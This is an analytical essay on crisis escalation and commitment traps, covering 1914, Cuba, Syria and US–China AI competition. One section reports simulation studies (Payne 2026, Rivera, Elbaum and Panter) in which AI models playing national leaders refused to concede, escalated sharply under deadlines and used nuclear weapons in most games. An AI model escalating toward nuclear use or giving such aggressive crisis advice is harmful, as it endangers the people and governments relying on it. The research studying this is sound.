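On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, but that evening, after a telegram from Wilhelm, he limited it to a partial mobilisation against Austria. Grey warned Germany that Britain would probably join a European war, but said mediation could still win Austria satisfaction. At 3 a.m. on the 30th Bethmann demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. That afternoon the Tsar gave in to his advisers and ordered general mobilisation. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to reverse the order, and declared war on 1 August.

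LibreTexts' *The July Crisis* notes that Russia's leaders insisted their early measures did not make war unavoidable. A mobilised Russian army could indeed have waited behind its own border. The German army could not wait, because its plan led almost directly from mobilisation to the invasion of Belgium, so Germany's mobilisation, unlike Russia's, was close to irreversible.

Because time was valuable, offers to negotiate also looked suspicious. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg quotes a Russian document of 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy during preparations for war. On 30 July 1914 the French urged Russia to say it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. The Germans had found out about some of these measures, so they had reason to doubt even a sincere request for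 more time.

### Did timetables take away the choice?

In *The Guns of August* (1962), Barbara Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The National Interest's *The Great War* calls this explanation mistaken, though it adds that the book was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

Trachtenberg agrees with Tuchman that Russia's general mobilisation cut short diplomacy that might have succeeded, but he does not think events simply swept the leaders along. Russia's leaders had begun preparing for war on 24 and 25 July and tried to keep the measures secret because they knew they might provoke Germany. The preparations also helped start the diplomacy they later cut short. Bethmann had assumed Russia was bluffing and pressed Austria to negotiate only when he learned of the partial mobilisation. The same news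 could have convinced him that war was coming anyway and that Germany should fight before Russia grew stronger.

Two other contributors to the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, put more blame on Germany. As Jervis summarises Copeland's argument, Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because this was perhaps its last good chance to fight Russia. If so, the order in which the armies mobilised does little to explain the war. Konrad Jarausch takes a position in between. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he argues that Germany took a "calculated risk" of continental war to make gains, and that it went wrong.

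More time would have helped if Trachtenberg is right about Bethmann, but not if Copeland is right about Germany. Bethmann's telegram at 3 a.m. is good evidence that at least the chancellor wanted a way out by then. But he had already had more than four weeks since the assassination, and had spent them supporting Austria. He was short of time only after the danger had become obvious. Trachtenberg finds it "astonishing" how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement. If diplomats had agreed on the details of a halt in Belgrade in the first half of July, Bethmann would have had something more definite to press on Vienna.

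### Twenty-one simulated crises

Military staff may ask AI models for advice, so it matters whether a deadline changes that advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

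On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. They picked from 30 options, which Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder. The models read descriptions of the options but never saw their numbers.

| Group | Options | Values | Range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
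| De-escalation | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender to symbolic gestures of restraint |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | All forces return to where they were before the crisis |
| Conventional escalation | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Saying nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to a strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Strike on a homeland base to a final warning |
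| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

No model chose any of the eight de-escalatory options. The mildest action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9 per cent of all choices). They de-escalated only by using less force, and conceded nothing. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

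Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at the deadline won, although half of these games ended well before then with an outright win. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 with one, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight deadline games.

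In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record when it predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes. Payne had included a rule that sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps to represent accidents, and it turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. The same rule produced GPT-5.2's only other all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

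A deadline can have this effect because it turns a losing position into a certain defeat. A side that is behind with twenty turns left can still hope to recover, but on the last turn it has nothing more to lose by gambling. The side that is ahead may then be in the most danger, particularly if it expects its opponent to remain as restrained as before.

But Payne's design makes the size of the effect uncertain, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, each leader was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, though he thinks the consistent pattern suggests the deadline was responsible. Claude's median peak was about 850 both with and without deadlines, so time pressure did not affect every model in the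 same way. A better test would run each story with and without a deadline.

The scoring may also explain much of the models' refusal to concede. On each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action gained ground, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules also gave threats against cities their full weight only once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could leave both better off, and a concession brought an immediate loss and nothing in return. Real rivals usually have some settlement that both prefer to war, but the experiment did not test whether the models would find one.

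### Earlier games and two simple remedies

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues warned about such models in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes their experiment. In each simulation, one of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, played eight countries over 14 days and chose from 27 actions. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they escalated. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare. It also reports that Xu and colleagues found similar dangers in 12 newer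 models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not remove them.

Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera's game to see whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They chose a small model, Mistral-7B, because its makers had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33, or 48 per cent. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to write privately about de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score to 2.76, 57 per cent below the original, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent.

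These remedies took little effort and had large effects, which suggests that some of the aggression came from how researchers had set up the games. But Elbaum and Panter tested one model in one scenario, which began peacefully, and ran each version ten times. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that conceded everything would have scored well. They also did not test the remedies under a deadline like those in Payne's games, when a government would most need them.

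### What the games can show about governments

Simulated crises can reveal a particular model's weaknesses at little cost. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. That is a good reason to test any model that gives advice in crises under both short and long deadlines, and to compare its answers to several wordings of the same question.

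The games cannot show how often a government advised by an AI model would go to war, because the models played leaders. A real adviser has to persuade a leader who has other sources and will live with the consequences. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Experienced officials might therefore reject a model's more extreme advice, or they might defer to it when they had only minutes to decide. To find out, researchers would have to put officials through the same simulated crisis with and without AI advice.

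All the models in these studies are out of date. By December 2026, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's was Gemini 4. Researchers would have to repeat the games to learn whether the newer models behave the same way.

Elbaum and Panter also warn that fast advice can do harm in a crisis, because leaders sometimes need to slow a problem down. If one side's staff can produce a plan in ten minutes, the other side may feel it has to answer just as quickly, even if neither government has set a deadline.

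### When AI speeds up AI research

Companies need months to train a large model and often years to build a data centre, so AI competition leaves much more time for talks than there was in July 1914. But arms control is slow too. The first US–Soviet agreements to limit strategic weapons took about two and a half years to negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may change while diplomats are still discussing it, leaving them with rules for systems nobody uses any more.

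If AI does more of the research that improves AI, this problem gets worse. If research moved twice as fast as it does now, talks lasting two and a half years would span five years of progress at today's pace.

The effect on a rival that is behind could be more serious. Suppose it trails by three months, and only the leader's research doubles in speed. Over six months of talks, the leader would make twelve months of progress at the old rate and the rival six, so the gap would grow from three months to nine. The rival would be in much the same position as Moltke, who complained on 28 July 1914 that Germany's military situation was getting worse by the day. It would have reason to demand that the leader slow down during the talks, or to act before they ended.

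Both sides' beliefs about the window matter as much as the window itself. In 1914, the belief among generals that the war would be short helped to rule out de-escalation, even though the war went on to last four years. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months' delay in AI could leave a country behind for good would have the same effect if governments accepted it, whether or not it was true. Evidence that a lead would bring smaller or slower advantages would therefore give negotiators more time, even if research did not slow down.

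### Measures that add time

If developers gave notice of a major training run, rivals would have time to ask questions before it began. In an agreement signed in Stockholm in 1986, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised 42 days' notice of military exercises involving at least 13,000 troops, which made it harder to disguise an attack as an exercise. An AI developer might similarly give 90 days' notice of any run above an agreed amount of computing power. But a rival could use that notice to decide when to start its own run, or to work out how long it has to sabotage the developer's, so notice would work better alongside a promise not to attack, such as the one Mazarr proposes. Notice also wouldn't cover improvements that developers make to a model after training.

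A waiting period would come later, after training ends but before a company releases the model or uses it to speed up its own research. Delaying the research use matters more here, because faster research leaves less time for everything else. The wait would mainly hurt the leading company. If it had a three-month lead and waited three months alone, it could lose the whole lead, so it would probably agree only if its rivals waited too. A wait of two or three weeks would be easier to accept, and would still give outside testers longer than the few days they have sometimes had.

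Requiring human approval for irreversible acts is the least demanding safeguard, and American and Chinese officials have endorsed human control of military AI in general terms. The need for the Tsar's approval delayed Russia's general mobilisation by about a day when he changed his mind on 29 July 1914, but he approved it on the 30th. People approved every fatal step of that crisis, usually on advice that there was no time left. An official with five minutes and a single recommendation from a machine would be in a worse position. Approval is more useful if the official must also see at least one option for stepping back and has the authority to postpone the decision. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that explicitly asking a model for such options makes a considerable difference.

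What happens when a deadline expires also matters. Austria broke off relations when its ultimatum ran out, and Payne's deadlines gave victory to whoever was ahead. Both rewarded a last-minute gamble. If a waiting period for a new model continued until both sides had answered each other's questions, neither would gain from such a gamble. Either side could delay its rival by asking more questions, but negotiators could limit this by allowing each side one extension of fixed length.

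## Commitment traps: how threats, promises and spending close exits

A government with plenty of time to negotiate may still be unable to step back because of what it has already said, promised or paid for. Some governments put themselves in this position on purpose. Schelling explained why with the game of chicken, in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Giving up the ability to swerve makes the threat to drive on more believable, but if both drivers do it at once, they are certain to crash.

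A threat or promise becomes a commitment trap when it later forces its maker into an action the maker would rather avoid.

### Audience costs

Political leaders can make it harder for themselves to back down by speaking in public. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a public confrontation between two leaders, each of whom can go to war, back down or escalate at any point. The leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute is about and also incurs an audience cost, the penalty that voters, elites or investors impose for retreating from a public position. This cost grows as the confrontation goes on.

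Suppose a leader would lose 3 units by fighting and 1 by conceding, so at first she would concede. Each public escalation, such as a televised warning or a troop deployment, adds 1 to her loss from conceding. After two escalations, she would lose 3 either way. After a third, she would lose 4 by conceding, so she would rather fight, even though the disputed territory and the enemy's army have not changed.

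Running up such penalties can help her, because a bluffer would be less willing to do it. If she takes her third step while her rival has taken only one, the rival can still retreat with a penalty of 2, and should. But both may take the third step before either knows how far the other will go, and then two governments that would each have conceded at the start go to war.

The model assumes that audience costs exist. Slantchev (2012) points out in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that it does not explain why voters would punish a leader for dropping a threat. Its best-known conclusion is that democracies make more credible threats than dictatorships, but Slantchev notes that this depends on a further assumption outside the mathematics.

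### Nuclear threats that bind the people who make them

The term "commitment trap" comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan. In the 1990s American officials hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, a policy they called "calculated ambiguity". In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, Sagan (2000) argued that an enemy already knows roughly how strong the American arsenal is and which interests the United States considers vital, so the hint changes only what a president would lose by doing nothing. It therefore deters an enemy only to the extent that it makes nuclear retaliation more likely.

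A threat of nuclear retaliation can make a chemical attack less likely and still raise the overall chance of nuclear use. In a hypothetical case, the chance of a chemical attack without the threat is 10 per cent and the chance of a nuclear response to an attack is 5 per cent, so the overall chance of nuclear use is 0.5 per cent. If the threat cut the chance of an attack to 4 per cent but raised the chance of a nuclear response to 60 per cent, the overall chance of nuclear use would be 2.4 per cent, nearly five times as high. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how much worse a nuclear strike would be than a chemical attack.

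Officials hoped that vague threats would deter adversaries without committing the government to act. Sagan doubts that governments are disciplined enough to keep their threats vague. In 1996 the defence secretary, William Perry, promised only an "absolutely overwhelming" response, but two years later the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used". Revealing a bluff also makes later ones harder to believe. President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation before the 1991 Gulf War but left Iraq uncertain. He and his advisers later disclosed this in their memoirs, so a future president may have to make a more explicit threat for similar adversaries to believe it.

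Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When American spy planes found some in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." The remark is good evidence that Kennedy felt bound by a fairly vague warning, but weaker evidence that the warning caused the crisis, because he also worried about Berlin and about what the missiles could do.

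### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that if Syria's government moved or used large amounts of its chemical weapons, it would cross a red line and "change my calculus". He did not say what he would do. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Obama had avoided military action in Syria for two years, but the American navy prepared to strike, and officials argued that nobody would believe American warnings if he did nothing.

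The exit then reopened. The British parliament voted against joining the attack, and on 31 August Obama said he would ask Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. On 9 September the secretary of state, John Kerry, said Syria could avoid a strike by handing over its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and within a week it had agreed on a plan with the United States. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared. They did not get everything, and in 2017 the Syrian air force killed dozens of people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

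Obama's statement pulled him towards a war he did not want, which fits Sagan's account, but it did not force him into one. He had not specified a response or a deadline, and most Americans opposed a strike. The harshest criticism came from foreign-policy experts and allies, who thought he had damaged American credibility.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

Researchers have tested this with surveys. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) told Americans about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some participants read that the US president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to use force but did not follow through. The outcome was the same, but 49 per cent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, against 33 per cent for the one who stayed out. Disapproval was higher when the president had escalated more before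 backing down. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats penalised Donald Trump equally for backing down.

The penalty a leader would face at home for backing down from a threat can only influence a rival that knows about it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested whether Americans expect foreign leaders to face this penalty. Its 1,404 American participants considered a foreign country that wanted the United States to leave a military base. In one version, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In another, he never made a threat. The share of participants who thought the leader's own people would approve of him was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was about the same whether the country was a democracy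 (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points). If Americans see Chinese leaders in this way, they may believe that Beijing would also find it hard to back down from a threat.

These experiments probably overstate the penalty for backing down. Participants read a few lines focused on the broken threat, whereas real voters hear about it among many other things, from politicians trying to justify it. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), an international-relations blog article, adds that people dislike inconsistency in politicians on any subject, so the results may have little to do with a country's credibility. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* notes that Tomz also did not compare the penalty for backing down with the political damage from going to war. A leader trapped by a threat has to weigh the two.

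### What happened to leaders who backed down

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom risked them. They kept most threats vague about what would trigger a response and what it would be, because a leader still finding out what the other side wants has good reason to stay flexible. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had usually already decided to fight.

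Voters do not always punish leaders who back down after making a threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, after Egypt nationalised the canal, Britain and France gave it twelve hours to pull its troops back and let theirs in. When Egypt refused, the two countries bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but they stopped within days because the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars. In Britain, 53 per cent of people said it was right to accept the ceasefire, and 34 per cent wanted to go on. The prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned two months later because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election.

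British voters had disliked the ultimatum from the start, with 49 per cent against issuing one in September and 34 per cent in favour. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public cares much more about the policy itself than about whether a leader's deeds match his words. President Carter did suffer for his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran, but the public had pushed him into threatening force to free the hostages. Most Americans already wanted stronger action in January 1980, three months before he made the threat.

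Trachtenberg reached a similar verdict in 2012 after reviewing about a dozen great-power crises. He found that democratic leaders tried not to bind themselves in public, and that their opponents paid little attention when leaders did make public commitments. Slantchev replies that these findings are hard to reconcile, because leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments that bound nobody. He also finds evidence of traps in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling to strengthen his bargaining position, and the government then suffered heavy political damage at home for accepting what Germans saw as a humiliation.

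Trachtenberg's historical evidence also leaves out the cases in which a commitment trap would have done the most harm. According to the course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises that the powers settled without war. That is a reasonable way to study whether threats win concessions, but it excludes crises in which both sides locked themselves in, because those end in war.

The surveys and the histories conflict less than they seem to. People dislike a broken threat, but they dislike a bad policy more, so a leader can usually retreat from a threat the public never supported. Retreating from one that voters or legislators demanded is much riskier. For AI, then, how often a president has promised to beat China matters less than how many powerful people would want to beat China anyway.

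### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game*, by the economist Martin Shubik (1971), shows how spending can trap people even if they have threatened nobody. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid and gets nothing.

In Martin Shubik's dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the top two bidders both pay what they bid. Anna bids 5 cents, hoping for a profit of 95, and Ben bids 10. Anna will lose 5 cents if she stops, so she bids 15, and they continue until Anna has bid 95 cents and Ben a dollar. Ben can no longer make a profit, but Anna will lose 95 cents if she stops and only 5 if she wins with a bid of $1.05. After she bids it, Ben will lose a dollar if he stops and 10 cents if he wins at $1.10. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes Shubik's advice to play it at a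 party with a large crowd, "when spirits are high", though two bids are enough for the trap to work.

Each bidder compares the cost of one more bid with what it might win, and the comparison favours bidding every time, so neither is throwing good money after bad. Their mistake was to enter without considering what the other would do. Together, Anna and Ben lose the sum of their bids minus the dollar. That is nothing early on, 95 cents when the bids stand at 95 cents and a dollar, and $2.95 when they reach $1.95 and $2. They would therefore lose least by agreeing to stop near the beginning, when neither yet feels any need to.

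In *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved that when every bidder plays the best response to the others, the auctioneer can't expect to collect more than the dollar is worth. Two such bidders may still bid away everything they could have gained, but three can all keep some of the prize by taking turns to jump from last place to first. When real auctions raise much more than a dollar, the likely reason is that people fail to look ahead, which they can learn to do.

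### Promises to win

American policy aims at "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a phrase that MacCarthy (2026) quotes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. Taken literally, this goal has no stopping point. China could satisfy it only by agreeing to stay behind for good, whereas a rival can meet a demand for inspections or for a ceiling on training runs. Any deal that treated the two countries as equals would then look like a broken promise.

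So far, talk of winning in AI has not bound the people who use it very tightly. In September 2026 the White House, while still committed to leading in AI, agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents. As in most of the threats that Snyder and Borghard studied, nobody has defined success or set a deadline for it, so a president could call almost any agreement a victory.

Company leaders make similar commitments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down and the United States to work with China on safety. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If pacing came to require a pause, his opponents could quote these statements back at him. He does leave himself a way out, adding that Anthropic would stop if it concluded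 that nobody could build AI safely. Public promises can also encourage restraint, because a company that has pledged to pause will look bad if it doesn't.

Rhetoric does more lasting damage when it leads to rules. According to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, and several American state attorneys general urged Congress to ban Chinese models from government devices. Both sides say they are protecting themselves from surveillance or attack. An official who later wanted to lift such a ban would have to explain why the product was no longer dangerous.

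### Contracts that need growth

AI companies order chips, buildings and electricity years before they know how much they will earn. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected its revenue to be running at a little over $20 billion a year by that December. A company in this position has to increase its revenue several times over to pay its bills, and investors expect much of that growth to come from better models.

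A contract for computing can close an exit by making it more expensive to hold back a model. For example, a company expects revenue of 130 next year if it releases a new model and 70 if it holds the model back. It needs computing worth 100 to train and run the new model, but only 50 to serve customers with the old one. Releasing would therefore bring a profit of 30 and holding back a profit of 20, so holding back costs the company 10. If it then signs a contract to pay 100 for computing whatever happens, holding back brings a loss of 30 and costs the company 60 compared with releasing. The new model is no safer than before, but the directors can no longer afford to wait unless lenders or suppliers give them more time.

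AI competition differs from the dollar auction in ways that should make stopping easier. Shubik's losing bidder gets nothing, whereas a company in second place still has customers, and its data centres keep most of their value during a halt in training because they can run existing models or safety experiments. A company could also provide for a halt in its contracts, for example with a right to postpone deliveries if a regulator orders a pause. Suppliers would charge for this, but less if the company negotiated it before a pause looked likely.

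Lenders, builders and chip makers are also an audience that can punish a retreat, and they can do so more severely than voters. A president who backs down may lose a few points of approval for a month, but a company that tells its lenders it has stopped developing better models may be unable to borrow, even if every lender privately thinks it was right to stop.

### Chip controls in law

The Commerce Department sets most American limits on selling AI chips to China, under a 2018 law that gives it wide discretion. The president can therefore relax them without asking Congress. In December 2025 Trump relaxed them for Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A few days earlier, senators from both parties had introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would make the department refuse licences for the most advanced chips for 30 months. In January 2026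 the House of Representatives passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet.

The executive branch has since acted on remote access itself. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which did not count as importing them. "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Because this is an interim final rule, it took effect before the Commerce Department had dealt with public comments, and the department can still amend or withdraw it. "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls" (The Washington Sun,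 3 December 2026) reported that Congress was still weighing stricter limits in statute as part of its annual defence bill.

Putting chip controls into law would make them more credible, because Beijing could no longer hope that a president would trade them for a share of Nvidia's sales. It would also make them harder to trade for anything else. If China rates the harm from accepting inspections at 4 and the benefit of ending the controls at 6, it should accept only if it thinks the chance that the controls will end is above two-thirds. It might put that chance at 80 per cent if the president can lift the controls alone, and at 50 per cent if Congress has to vote. In the second case, China would refuse a deal that both governments wanted.

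Laws of this kind can outlive their purpose by decades. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of a trade act that became law in January 1975, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. Russians were soon free to leave, but Congress did not lift the amendment for Russia until December 2012. Presidential waivers kept trade going in the meantime, but Russian leaders complained about the amendment for twenty years.

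Voters may be less of an obstacle than Congress to a president who wants to relax chip controls. *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment about tariffs, found that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise them but generally supported backing down. The result may not fully apply to chip controls, which are partly a security measure.

### Do firm commitments bring rivals to the table?

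Defenders of tough commitments say that a rival has no reason to negotiate with a government that might give way for nothing. They can point to Syria, which gave up most of its chemical weapons only under threat of attack. The statistical model in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) also suggests that when a state faces higher audience costs, other states are less likely to start a dispute with it, though it becomes more likely to start one itself. Amodei's plan depends on the same idea, since he wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while keeping its chip controls.

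Obama's threat to strike Syria produced a deal because he could call off the strike once Syria complied. If Congress had already ordered him to attack, Syria would have gained nothing by giving up its chemical weapons. A threat needs to come with a believable promise that compliance will avert the punishment, and the steps that make a government's threats more credible often make that promise harder to believe.

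Pressure can also change what the rival wants. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, argues that American export controls hardened Beijing's existing resolve to make its own advanced technology. If so, the controls lose bargaining value as Chinese chips improve. Relief worth 6 to China today may be worth only 3 in a few years. If accepting inspections is a loss of 4 for China, it would then refuse them even if it were certain that the controls would be lifted in return.

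The defenders are right that Washington should not give up its controls for nothing, but it can hold firm on its terms and still leave open whether the controls stay. A law could keep chip controls in place until China accepted specified inspections, and then require the president to lift them. Such a law would be as hard to trade away for little in return as a permanent ban, and Beijing would know what it had to do to get the controls lifted.

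## Saving face: how leaders retreat without appearing to lose

Beijing might know what it had to do to end American chip controls and still refuse, because accepting inspections under pressure would look like surrender. Face-saving means arranging a retreat so that it does not look like a defeat to those whose judgment matters. It lowers the penalty for backing down, and can do so without changing the terms of the deal. The leader in the earlier example would lose 3 by fighting and 4 by conceding, because three public escalations had each added 1 to the loss from conceding. If a good excuse cancelled two of those additions, she would lose only 2 by conceding and would again prefer it to fighting.

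Leaders can keep a concession secret or present it as unrelated to the dispute. They can choose words that each side can interpret differently, yield to a third party instead of the rival, or say that new information has changed their minds. Kennedy and Khrushchev used most of these methods in October 1962.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. Six days later he demanded on television that Khrushchev remove the missiles, and announced that the navy would stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He called this a "quarantine", because a blockade is traditionally an act of war.

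On 24 October U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, asked the Soviet Union to stop sending arms and the United States to suspend the quarantine for two to three weeks. Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy did not, because Soviet crews could have finished the missile sites in the meantime. The next day, at Washington's quiet suggestion, U Thant asked for less: that Khrushchev keep his ships away from the American navy for a few days, and that Kennedy avoid a confrontation with them. Both accepted. Khrushchev had already ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back, but he could now say he was holding others back because the United Nations had asked him to.

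In a private letter on the 26th, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On the 27th he publicly demanded that the United States also withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which borders the Soviet Union. Kennedy told his advisers that most people would see this as "a very fair trade". Several objected that Turkey and the other NATO allies would think Washington had traded away their defence to protect itself.

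Kennedy replied publicly to the first letter and accepted its terms. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the 15 Jupiters in Turkey would be removed within four or five months. He added that the United States would never admit to a bargain and needed an answer the next day. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he was withdrawing the missiles.

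Kennedy also had a fallback. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed in 1987 that the president had arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, to hold a statement in which U Thant would publicly propose the missile trade. If Khrushchev had rejected the private assurance, Kennedy could have accepted the same trade as a UN proposal.

### What the secret cost

Kennedy and eight advisers knew about the assurance on the Jupiters, but Vice-President Lyndon Johnson and the allies did not. The secrecy worked well for Kennedy at home, where his approval rating rose from about 61 to 74 per cent.

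Keeping the missile trade secret hurt Khrushchev. He could show his colleagues an American promise not to invade Cuba, but he could not tell the world that he had also got American missiles out of Turkey. Chinese leaders accused him of capitulating, and when his colleagues removed him in 1964, Cuba was among their complaints. He also had little proof of the American promise on Turkey. When he set out the trade in a letter to President Kennedy, Robert Kennedy handed it back to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, saying that such a document might surface one day and ruin his own career.

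Outsiders concluded that President Kennedy had won through firmness alone. In December 1962 a magazine article based on official sources accused Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, of wanting "a Munich" because he had suggested giving up the Jupiters. Robert Kennedy's 1969 memoir mentioned the missiles in Turkey but denied there had been a deal. In 1989 its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted that he had cut evidence of the deal from the diaries. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that keeping the deal secret had misled colleagues, allies and successors into believing "it had been enough to stand firm".

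Some critics trace American overconfidence in Vietnam to this mistake, but the link is hard to establish because Bundy, Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, all knew about the trade and still advised escalation. Johnson is the better example, since he made the decisions without knowing about the trade. An AI bargain could mislead people similarly. If Washington quietly eased chip licences and Beijing postponed a large training run, many Americans would credit the chip controls and demand stricter ones the next time.

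### Concessions that look unrelated

The United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey openly in April 1963 but kept the connection with Cuba secret. Officials explained that the Jupiters were obsolete, which was true, and that submarines carrying Polaris missiles would replace them. The United States also removed its Jupiters from Italy, which made the explanation more convincing.

An unacknowledged trade is useful when critics object to the bargain more than to the action itself. A member of Congress who would never agree to reward China for accepting inspections might not mind if the Commerce Department updated its list of restricted chips a few months later. But each side has to trust the other to complete a trade that neither can mention, and officials have to resist boasting about it.

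When the US administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that this was part of a deal over Chinese magnets. He said America was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that some Chinese leaders had found this insulting, and that regulators had responded by discouraging purchases. The regulators also cited concerns about the chip's security, so the insult may not have been decisive, but Lutnick's remarks had made it embarrassing for Beijing to accept something it had wanted.

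### The letter about the spy plane

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China demanded an apology, but the United States said it had nothing to apologise for.

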